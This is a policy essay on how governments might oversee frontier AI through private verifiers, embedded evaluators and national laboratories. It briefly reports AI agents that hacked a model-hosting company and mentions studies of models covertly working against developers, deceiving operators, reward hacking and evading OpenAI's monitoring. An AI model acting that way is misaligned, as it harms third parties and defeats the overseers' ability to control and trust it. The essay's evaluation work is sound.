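*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident, and license regulators that can show their methods achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures know what the public wants from AI but lack the technical knowledge to turn it into detailed rules. Private regulators could hire specialists at market pay and update their methods quickly.

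The scheme depends on the government noticing when a private regulator is too lenient. An agency can check for frequent harms, such as chatbots giving false medical advice, by sampling the answers. It can't do this for a catastrophe that might happen once or never, so a lenient regulator could keep a clean record for years while attracting the companies that want the easiest test.

The 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that opt in. In return, those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misuse their models. California's SB 813 began as a bill of this kind.

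### California's SB 813

Under the version of the bill that Senator Jerry McNerney put forward in March 2025, California's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a model injured someone or damaged property, the developer could defend itself in court by showing that the model was certified at the time. The law firm Pillsbury called this protection a "certification shield", and the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described it as civil immunity. Later, the bill offered only a "rebuttable presumption", meaning that a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

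Lawmakers then dropped the protection altogether. The bill described in a January 2026 analysis by the California Legislature would have created a state commission to designate the verifiers. On August 24, lawmakers also removed the commission and provisions directing the state to write safety standards. The Assembly passed the amended bill 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and it became law on September 9.

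Under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations." The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise on staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free of control by the companies they assess. A verifier may charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), deals with the registration of AI auditors.

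So the state will choose the verifiers without first deciding what a safe model is. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that the bill sets no minimum experience for verifiers and doesn't require independent validation of their methods. It wanted California to rely on international standards and accreditation instead. The international committee it pointed to has published more than 20 AI standards, but frontier AI still has no requirements nearly as detailed as those for aircraft designs. BSA's objection about competence is stronger, because an agency that can't judge an evaluation itself will find it hard to tell a good verifier from a persuasive one.

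### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

The best argument for legal protection is that developers need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. A developer that lets outsiders examine its safety work pays for the audit and creates a written record that someone could later use against it in court. Legal protection compensates for both. It also gives companies some certainty, since courts have little experience deciding what reasonable care means when training a frontier model.

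Protection also weakens a company's incentive to do more than the certificate requires. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a billion-dollar accident by two percentage points. If the company would have to pay for the whole accident, the safeguard saves it $20 million on average and is worth buying. If a certificate gives immunity and the verifier doesn't require this safeguard, the company saves nothing by adding it. A rebuttable presumption is milder, but if it cuts the victims' chances of winning to 25%, the expected saving is $5 million, still less than the safeguard costs.

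This matters more because AI standards don't include every worthwhile safeguard, and developers keep changing their models after anyone has checked them. The person harmed also had no part in choosing the verifier but would bear the losses from its mistakes. Protection for certified firms therefore seems premature, though that could change once verifiers have a record that people can examine.

Under California's final law, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. BSA fears that this will push companies to get audits for legal defence, and that courts won't know which standards count as "identified". It asked for a clause barring lawyers from using the absence of an audit to prove negligence, but the final law doesn't include one. Some pressure to get an audit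 is probably useful in a voluntary scheme, but uncertainty about which standards count doesn't help anyone.

### The proposal for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. An auditor would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

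| Level | What supports the auditor's conclusions | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly information from the company, with conclusions about particular systems | The best existing practice, recommended as the baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
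| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, across the company's relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors get more access at higher audit levels. Depending on the audit, they could examine the inside of the model, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, and governance documents, and they could interview staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Because AI systems change often, the audit's conclusions would expire automatically when an important assumption stopped being true.

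Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and its inspectors re-examine selected audits by accounting firms. The AI version would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

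Several of the paper's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that do this kind of assessment or would benefit from demand for it. They are therefore partly arguing for their own line of work, although they also propose rules that would constrain it.

The proposal's main constraint is the shortage of qualified people. Only a few hundred people worldwide do such work, by the paper's estimate. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took more than half a person-year to study one question. If ten developers each needed a resident team of six for each of the four kinds of risk, that would require 240 people. That could be most of the existing workforce, and government testing institutes recruit from the same group. A licensing scheme could therefore make it harder for the state to hire its own experts, unless it also pays to train new ones.

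### What happened when Gujarat stopped companies choosing their auditors

The best experiment on how to pay private verifiers took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires highly polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Factories used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

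They left 240 plants under the old system and made several changes at once for the other 233. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually soon afterward. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that about 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, so the auditors evidently knew that their clients needed passing results.

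The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better firms can't explain the whole difference. The plants also reduced their pollution by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much pollution varies between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Gujarat later began assigning auditors at random across the state.

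The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The plants also had a reason to respond to honest reports, since the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity.

In a second experiment with the Gujarat regulator, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists doubled the inspection rate for some plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's inspectors did when they chose which plants to visit. Random selection works well for choosing auditors, but the regulator's knowledge was still valuable for choosing which plants to inspect.

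### What an AI scheme could copy

The central pool would be the easiest part to adopt. A state could charge large developers a levy and pay verifiers a fixed fee from it. California's law instead allows the audited company to pay. METR avoids this conflict by taking no payment for its assessments, but it still depends on companies for computing. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The analysis also relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A public pool could buy those credits and pay for a rival company's model to do the analysis.

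Random assignment is harder because there are perhaps only half a dozen qualified evaluators, and a draw could pick one whose staff used to work for the developer. The agency could first exclude evaluators with clear conflicts of interest and then draw from the rest. Even a draw between two would stop a developer from dropping an evaluator for writing a critical report.

Back-checks may suit AI better than they suit factories. A smokestack's emissions may have changed by the time an inspector returns, whereas an official with access to a saved version of a model can rerun the same test on it. Checking a fifth of the results at random also deters falsification more than that fraction suggests. The chance of checking at least one false result is 20% if an auditor falsified one, 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) if they falsified five, and 89% if they falsified ten. Because scores vary between runs, the agency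 would have to repeat each test often enough to tell a false report from random variation.

A back-check needs something that two people can measure independently. Gujarat had a legal limit and an accepted instrument to measure against it. An AI agency could check whether a model really failed a particular hacking test, but it couldn't check in the same way whether a developer's monitoring is good enough, because that is partly a matter of judgment. Only the state's own staff, or a second verifier, could challenge a verifier's conclusion about monitoring. In the United States, nobody has the power to close a lab after a bad report, so honest audits may change AI developers' behaviour less than they changed the factories'.

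### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

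Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun to receive inside access. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company can't veto what they publish, though it can require them to redact sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, though on narrower terms.

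Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors stationed in banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and too close to the people it studies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

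METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, and Anthropic prepared changes in response. METR published both its original review and an updated one. Anthropic then gave METR more access than before, so METR kept its position despite the critical finding. This is good evidence that METR was independent on this occasion, but Gyges is right that the arrangement lasts only as long as the company wants it to.

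### OpenAI's four assessors

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements for four organisations to work at the company, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it will study | Main limit |
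|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on publishing what employees tell them |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | Covers one run. A separate test of OpenAI's monitoring has only preliminary agreement |
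| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The Transluce row draws on its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than an audit. It sells tools for examining the inside of AI models, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an independent check.

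Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the clearest example of what a company can control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the agreement.

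Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in any depth with staff who aren't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

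Von Arx objects that an evaluator with a fixed list of documents and colleagues can test the claims it already has in mind, but the most useful information may come from an engineer who mentions a problem nobody had thought to list. Free access isn't enough by itself, since the New York Fed's examiners had much more freedom inside the banks and still missed or played down many problems. But an assessor with a narrow scope agreed with the company is much less likely to come across something important by chance.

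Still, there is some evidence that assessments of this kind influence developers. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026, reported several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. When METR's testing began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors all of them for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. No government was involved. OpenAI may have already planned this change, but its timing and subject are consistent with METR's work having influenced it.

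### What a government could learn from METR's report

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public account of how fast a leading company is improving its models. AP (2026) and other news organisations reported its main estimate, that progress was about twice as fast as before. That estimate depends heavily on the method, which an official who read only the figure would miss.

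The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

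A government with its own testers could investigate both explanations without any of Anthropic's secrets, rather than only noting that METR considered them. The testers could write new tasks that no developer had seen and try them on older and newer models from several companies. The first explanation would look more likely if Anthropic's older models did much better on the new tasks than their original scores suggested. The second would look more likely if the other companies' models did much worse than their benchmark scores implied.

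Much of the rest depends on Anthropic's internal data. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but considered that figure very uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Both judgments matter to a government because they affect how long it has to prepare for much more capable models. Nobody can check them properly with public models, because they concern how Anthropic does its research.

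METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, to show readers what Anthropic had redacted. METR adds that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing the secret information. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic had a sensible reason to keep this material out of a public report, but that reason doesn't apply to a government official with a security clearance, who could read it in private. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing full audit reports with company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and publishing a shorter version. To get the full version, a regulator would need a legal right to it or the company's consent. It would also need staff who could judge whether METR's reading of ambiguous data was the best one, because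 otherwise it would have to rely on METR's interpretation despite having the evidence.

The public record also doesn't show whether METR's assessment changed Anthropic's own decisions. On November 10, five days after METR published its doubts about whether the July models were still below the company's early-warning threshold, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and didn't credit METR.

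California's SB 813 wouldn't have solved this problem. It requires each designated verifier to send the state a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding sources, but not its findings about any AI model. The state's agency would have to ask for those, and it would need people who know which questions to ask. Some governments are already closer to the work, since METR has ties to Britain's AISI and the EU's AI Office. But the expertise METR builds stays at METR, so a government that relied on it would have to start again if METR lost its access or funding.

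## National laboratories

A government is less likely to lose expertise at a national laboratory than at METR, because it owns the land, buildings, equipment and secret data and pays a contractor to run the laboratory. The US Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors manage all but one. The laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the findings in the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill that Congress never passed.

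Three of the 17 national laboratories look after America's nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia designs most of the other parts. All three answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency inside the Energy Department.

### Government property, contractor staff

The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, when the University of California ran Los Alamos for the army. If the contract changes hands, most of the staff stay and get a new employer, but the change can still unsettle them. When the Energy Department put the Los Alamos contract out to tender in 2005, the NNSA required bidders to match current workers' pension benefits because a change of contractor might have led to early retirements, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005).

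Nearly all the laboratories are also federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The Defense Department and other agencies sponsor FFRDCs too, and universities or nonprofits run most of them. An FFRDC works mainly for its sponsor under an agreement that lasts up to five years and is usually renewed. It has access to government plans and company data that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, it must disclose its affairs to the sponsor, get the sponsor's approval for outside work, and not use its position to compete with private companies. It can still do research with companies, but it doesn't depend on selling its services to them.

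Contractor employees are not civil servants, so their pay can follow the market for similar jobs, though the government still controls the total. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), the NNSA reviews each contractor's yearly pay plan and any unusual change to pay or benefits. The agency aims to decide within 60 days but didn't track how long decisions took, and one contractor reported waiting three to six months. Another said it could match competitors' base salaries but not their bonuses and stock options, which make up much of the pay at AI companies.

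Work on weapons requires a clearance similar to Top Secret. In 2005, contractors told GAO that clearances took one to two years. Most sites gave new recruits unclassified research while they waited, but a small testing office might not have any to offer.

The funding is large and long-lasting. The NNSA committed more than $18 billion to its contractors in fiscal year 2023. But it has only about 1,800 federal staff to oversee some 55,000 contractor employees, roughly one for every 30, and its administrator told Congress in 2023 that it struggled with high attrition among those staff. GAO has listed the Energy Department's management of contractors as a high-risk area for three decades. The contractors have most of the expertise, as Boeing does in its relationship with the FAA.

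### Keeping weapons expertise without weapons tests

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. Weapons designers had learned their trade by predicting the results of underground explosions and then checking their predictions. The laboratories had to keep vouching for the weapons as those designers retired.

The U.S. Code's *Stockpile stewardship program* lists preserving the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons as the first purpose of the programme that replaced nuclear testing. Staff inspect ageing warheads for defects, set off explosions that produce no nuclear yield, and use giant lasers to recreate some of the conditions inside a bomb. They check their computer simulations against these experiments and records from the old tests. Younger scientists can therefore still find out when their predictions are wrong, though no experiment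 tests a whole weapon.

The transition was rough. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999) found a workforce that was ageing and uncertain about its future. Its first recommendation, aimed at morale, was that the president and Congress tell staff clearly and repeatedly that their work was vital. It also recommended giving contractors more freedom over personnel matters and making more use of former employees. An expert panel reporting to Congress on the stockpile (2001) still found "deep morale and personnel problems".

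| Period | Contractor workforce | Hiring and departures |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | About 52,000 | Testing stops and cuts begin |
| 2000–2003 | About 26,000 by 2003, of whom 10,200 had critical skills | Sites hired 69% more critically skilled people than they lost |
| 2018–2023 | About 55,000 in 2022 | Between 5.3% and just over 12% left each year; around 8% in 2023 |

GAO's figures cover the weapons plants as well as the laboratories. The last figure also includes staff who don't work on weapons, so the workforce did not actually double. The attrition rates were similar to those of the federal government as a whole.

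If 8% of staff left each year and everyone had the same chance of leaving, 43% of today's staff would still be there in ten years (0.92¹⁰). At 12%, 28% would. Actual departures are less even. Sandia's director said that people were leaving disproportionately after three to seven years (Ambrose, 2024, *Nuclear Security Lab Directors Spotlight Workforce and Infrastructure Needs*). GAO found that it takes two to three years to train someone for a critical job, so Sandia was losing many people soon after they finished training.

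Money and politics also affected retention. Funding for weapons work fell for about two decades after the Cold War and then rose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2020). Livermore's director said in 2024 that the lab had been shrinking while the country couldn't agree on the future of its nuclear weapons, and then grew by more than 3,000 people in five years. Los Alamos grew by 5,000 over a similar period. Livermore's director also said a downturn in the technology industry had made it easier to recruit in the San Francisco Bay Area. The boom in AI hiring makes it harder to recruit AI specialists there.

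The laboratories' record is good evidence that a state can keep rare skills for decades, but weapons scientists are easier to keep than AI testers. Few other employers can use a warhead designer's most specialised knowledge, and it stays relevant because the warheads are decades old. Many employers want people who know how to probe a 2024 language model, and that knowledge soon goes out of date. A laboratory for AI would have to let its staff work on new models constantly to keep their expertise current.

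### The annual letters

Every year, the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories must say whether their weapons are safe and will work. President Clinton set up this assessment in 1995 to replace the confidence that nuclear tests had given, and the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Security Laboratories' Annual Reporting of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Assessment* (2004) records that Congress later wrote it into law. The U.S. Code now sets out the procedure in *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*.

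Each director appoints a "red team" that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. The team reviews and challenges the assessment and reports to the director. The NNSA can also set up a second team from the rival design laboratory. This team has access to all the test data and can make its own calculations and run its own experiments. By December 1 the director sends a report to the energy secretary and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Energy and Defense Departments. In it, the director must summarise the red team's findings and say whether an underground nuclear test is necessary. The director must also disclose anything that makes the assessment less reliable.

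The energy and defense secretaries then have until February 1 to give the president every report "without change". They can add comments, but only separately. The president must forward everything to Congress by March 15. If the president misses that deadline, the directors and the commander of US Strategic Command, who also writes a report, must brief the congressional defense committees by March 30.

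Another provision, the U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability*, gives the people who write the reports a protection that CAISI's staff lack. Nobody, including a senior presidential appointee, may stop a laboratory director from giving the president or Congress a professional view of the stockpile, or punish the director for doing so.

This is probably the strongest channel that any US government scientists have to the country's leaders. A politician who disliked a director's judgement would have to put the objection in writing, next to the original. It is hard to know how often the reports have changed a decision, because the law requires them to be classified.

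The law does less about the directors' own interests. A director who reports that the stockpile needs more research or newer components is also describing work for the laboratory. The Los Alamos Study Group (2010), which campaigns against nuclear weapons, accused the directors of using other letters to Congress to lobby for the kind of stockpile they wanted. It argued that their technical observations could not be separated from their policy preferences. The group is a committed opponent of the laboratories, but the directors do design the weapons and also advise on which ones the country needs.

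Outside reviewers can help with this, but they are less well protected than the directors, who are protected by law. The 1999 commission recommended a permanent advisory committee. Congress created one for the NNSA, and it began work in 2001 with distinguished physicists and retired officers among its members. It was abruptly abolished in June 2003, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *National Nuclear Security Administration Panel Dismissed* (2003).

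### Livermore's X-ray laser

The best-documented case of a laboratory overselling its own work involved a weapon that Livermore worked on in the 1980s for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. A nuclear bomb would explode in space and, in the instant before it destroyed everything around it, its energy would produce X-ray beams to hit Soviet missiles. Livermore called its first design Excalibur and a much brighter, mostly theoretical version Super-Excalibur.

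Edward Teller, who had helped found Livermore, wrote to senior officials about the laser's promise. His colleague Lowell Wood briefed the director of the CIA. Roy Woodruff, the associate director in charge of weapons design and later of all defence systems, thought both were exaggerating. He drafted two letters correcting Teller. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send them, and Woodruff didn't.

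Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985 and filed a grievance in 1987, claiming that Batzel had retaliated against him. The dispute became public in October 1987, when the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) reported his charges. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), requested by a congressman, compared what Teller and Wood had said with Livermore's official statements.

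| What Teller or Wood said | Woodruff's objection | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions (Teller, 1983) | The agreement was only qualitative | Three weeks later, Woodruff himself reported "excellent quantitative agreement" for two of the three results |
| The laser was ready for engineering (Teller, 1983) | Livermore still had to do critical physics experiments | Woodruff's successor agreed with him |
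| One laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force (Teller, 1984) | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported it |
| Tests had produced a certain amount of laser energy (Wood, 1985) | They had not | Livermore believed the figure at the time, then corrected its test results |

GAO's audit is less favourable to Woodruff than the popular story of a lone whistleblower. Livermore's official briefings, including some of his own, had made many of the same claims about brightness and timing. He also had other chances to give his opinion, including a meeting with the president's science adviser and a briefing of about two hours for Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, though he left nothing in writing. Batzel objected to the letter to Nitze partly because it discussed funding, which was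 supposed to go through the Energy Department. GAO did not decide who was right about the physics, and the Livermore scientists it interviewed disagreed.

But the audit doesn't clear the laboratory, because if the official channel was also too optimistic, officials in Washington had even less chance of hearing a sober view. The Energy Department asked two people to investigate, a former president of Sandia and a former director of Livermore who had helped to found it. They concluded that Teller and Wood were optimists who had spoken for themselves. The former Sandia president also concluded that Batzel had been entitled to ask Woodruff not to put his opposing views in writing. The officials who had heard the claims said they hadn't felt misled.

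The energy secretary, John Herrington, said he favoured free expression inside the laboratory but cautioned weapons scientists against disagreeing in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. On the other side, Fortney Stark, a Democratic congressman, attacked GAO's audit concerning the X-ray laser, which never became a weapon, and called on GAO to retract it. GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

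Protecting a laboratory from politicians does not stop it from being partial to its own work. The legal protection that laboratory directors now have prevents politicians from silencing them, but it would not have helped Woodruff, who was not a director and whose letters were held back by one. The annual assessment would not have covered the X-ray laser either, because the laser was never in the stockpile. A red team from Los Alamos would have been more useful, because its members would have understood the physics without having their own programme at stake.

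### The laboratories' work on frontier AI

The NNSA has an advantage over AI companies in testing for nuclear risks because information about nuclear weapons design is secret by law. A company's staff may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is a textbook fact or a dangerous secret. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic put a copy of a model in a top-secret computing environment so that the specialists could ask it classified questions.

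That work led to a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation from an ordinary one about nuclear power, medicine or history. The list was unclassified, so the company's engineers could use it. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier was right about 96% of the time in preliminary tests on artificial conversations. It caught roughly 95% of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones.

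The division of labour is sensible, since the NNSA contributed knowledge that Anthropic couldn't legally have, and Anthropic did the engineering. The test was easy, though, because real people with bad intentions may write very differently from artificial ones. A clean record on a small sample also leaves room for false alarms. A classifier that flags none of 300 harmless conversations could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 1% (statisticians' "rule of three" divides 3 by the number of trials), which would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. The public account of the partnership comes mainly from Anthropic, so outsiders can't see what the NNSA concluded about the model itself.

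Biology needs a different kind of test because much of the difficulty lies in doing laboratory work, not in knowing the facts. In July 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a study of whether an AI model that can see and speak would help experts and beginners carry out standard procedures, such as putting foreign genes into bacteria. The study would measure "uplift", the difference between how well people do with the model and without it. Los Alamos has the laboratories and biosafety staff for this work, which few AI companies have.

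These laboratories are also customers and partners of the companies. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists at all three weapons laboratories. That July, Livermore made Claude available to its entire staff of about 10,000. In November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories. In December the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations to support the mission, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

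These partnerships give laboratory scientists daily experience of the models, and a tester who uses a model for real research will probably notice things that a benchmark misses. They also create a conflict of interest that the FFRDC rules don't remove. Even a laboratory that takes no money from a developer has a reason to evaluate its model leniently if the laboratory's scientists depend on that model and the energy secretary has promoted it as part of a national mission. A harsh evaluation would embarrass the laboratory's own programme, much as Woodruff's letters would have embarrassed Livermore's. No public evidence suggests that the partnerships have softened a test result. The department could reduce the risk by using evaluators from a laboratory that doesn't work with the developer, but so many agreements are in force that there may be few such laboratories left.

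### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

Members of Congress have proposed several times that the laboratories test AI for the government. The Office of Senator Luján's *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023) argued that the Energy Department had the strongest AI expertise of any federal agency and was the only one with the computing power and data to build and test advanced systems. That comparison left out companies. Livermore's El Capitan, which became the world's fastest known supercomputer in 2024, has about 44,000 of the processors used for AI, while xAI had around 200,000 at one site by the middle of 2025. Testing needs far less computing power than training, so the laboratories could still do it.

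The 2024 bill would have given the department $2.4 billion a year for five years for AI work, including risk evaluation, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that imposes requirements on the companies but provides no money. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) presented it as a sign that both parties still wanted to address AI's biggest risks while the White House was warning against regulation.

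The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up a testing programme for any AI system that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over the model's code, training data and weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). They couldn't release a system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The testers would run classified evaluations, attack the models as skilled criminals would, and give each developer a formal report. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, then update it every year. The programme would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligent AI, "including potential nationalization". It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed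 it.

The bill's greatest strength is the power to demand weights and training data. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo don't have this power and must negotiate for much less access. The fine is weaker than it looks because the minimum comes to $365 million a year, which the largest developers could afford, though the bill sets no maximum.

The bill requires testing but sets no standard that a model must pass. A dangerous finding would have no automatic consequence, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release the model. The omission may be deliberate, since one stated purpose of the bill is to give Congress evidence for later rules, and there is no agreed standard yet.

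The categories of harm are also very broad. Laboratory scientists could test for some of them, such as sabotage of infrastructure and AI that deceives its operators. But the categories also include a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, which no test of a single model can measure and which nuclear laboratories know little about. The definition of losing control covers a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so an ordinary software fault might count.

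The 10²⁶ threshold could become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution. Clearances take many months, so to meet the 90-day deadline the programme would have to start with people who already have them. The weapons laboratories are the obvious source, but the bill doesn't name any laboratory, and their cleared staff already have jobs maintaining the stockpile.

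The bill has no equivalent of the rule that the directors' reports go to the president unchanged. The testers' findings would reach Congress through a plan written by the energy secretary, who is also responsible for the Genesis Mission. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence or two requiring the laboratories to send their classified findings directly to the relevant committees.

According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill's last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

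### FFRDCs as independent assessors

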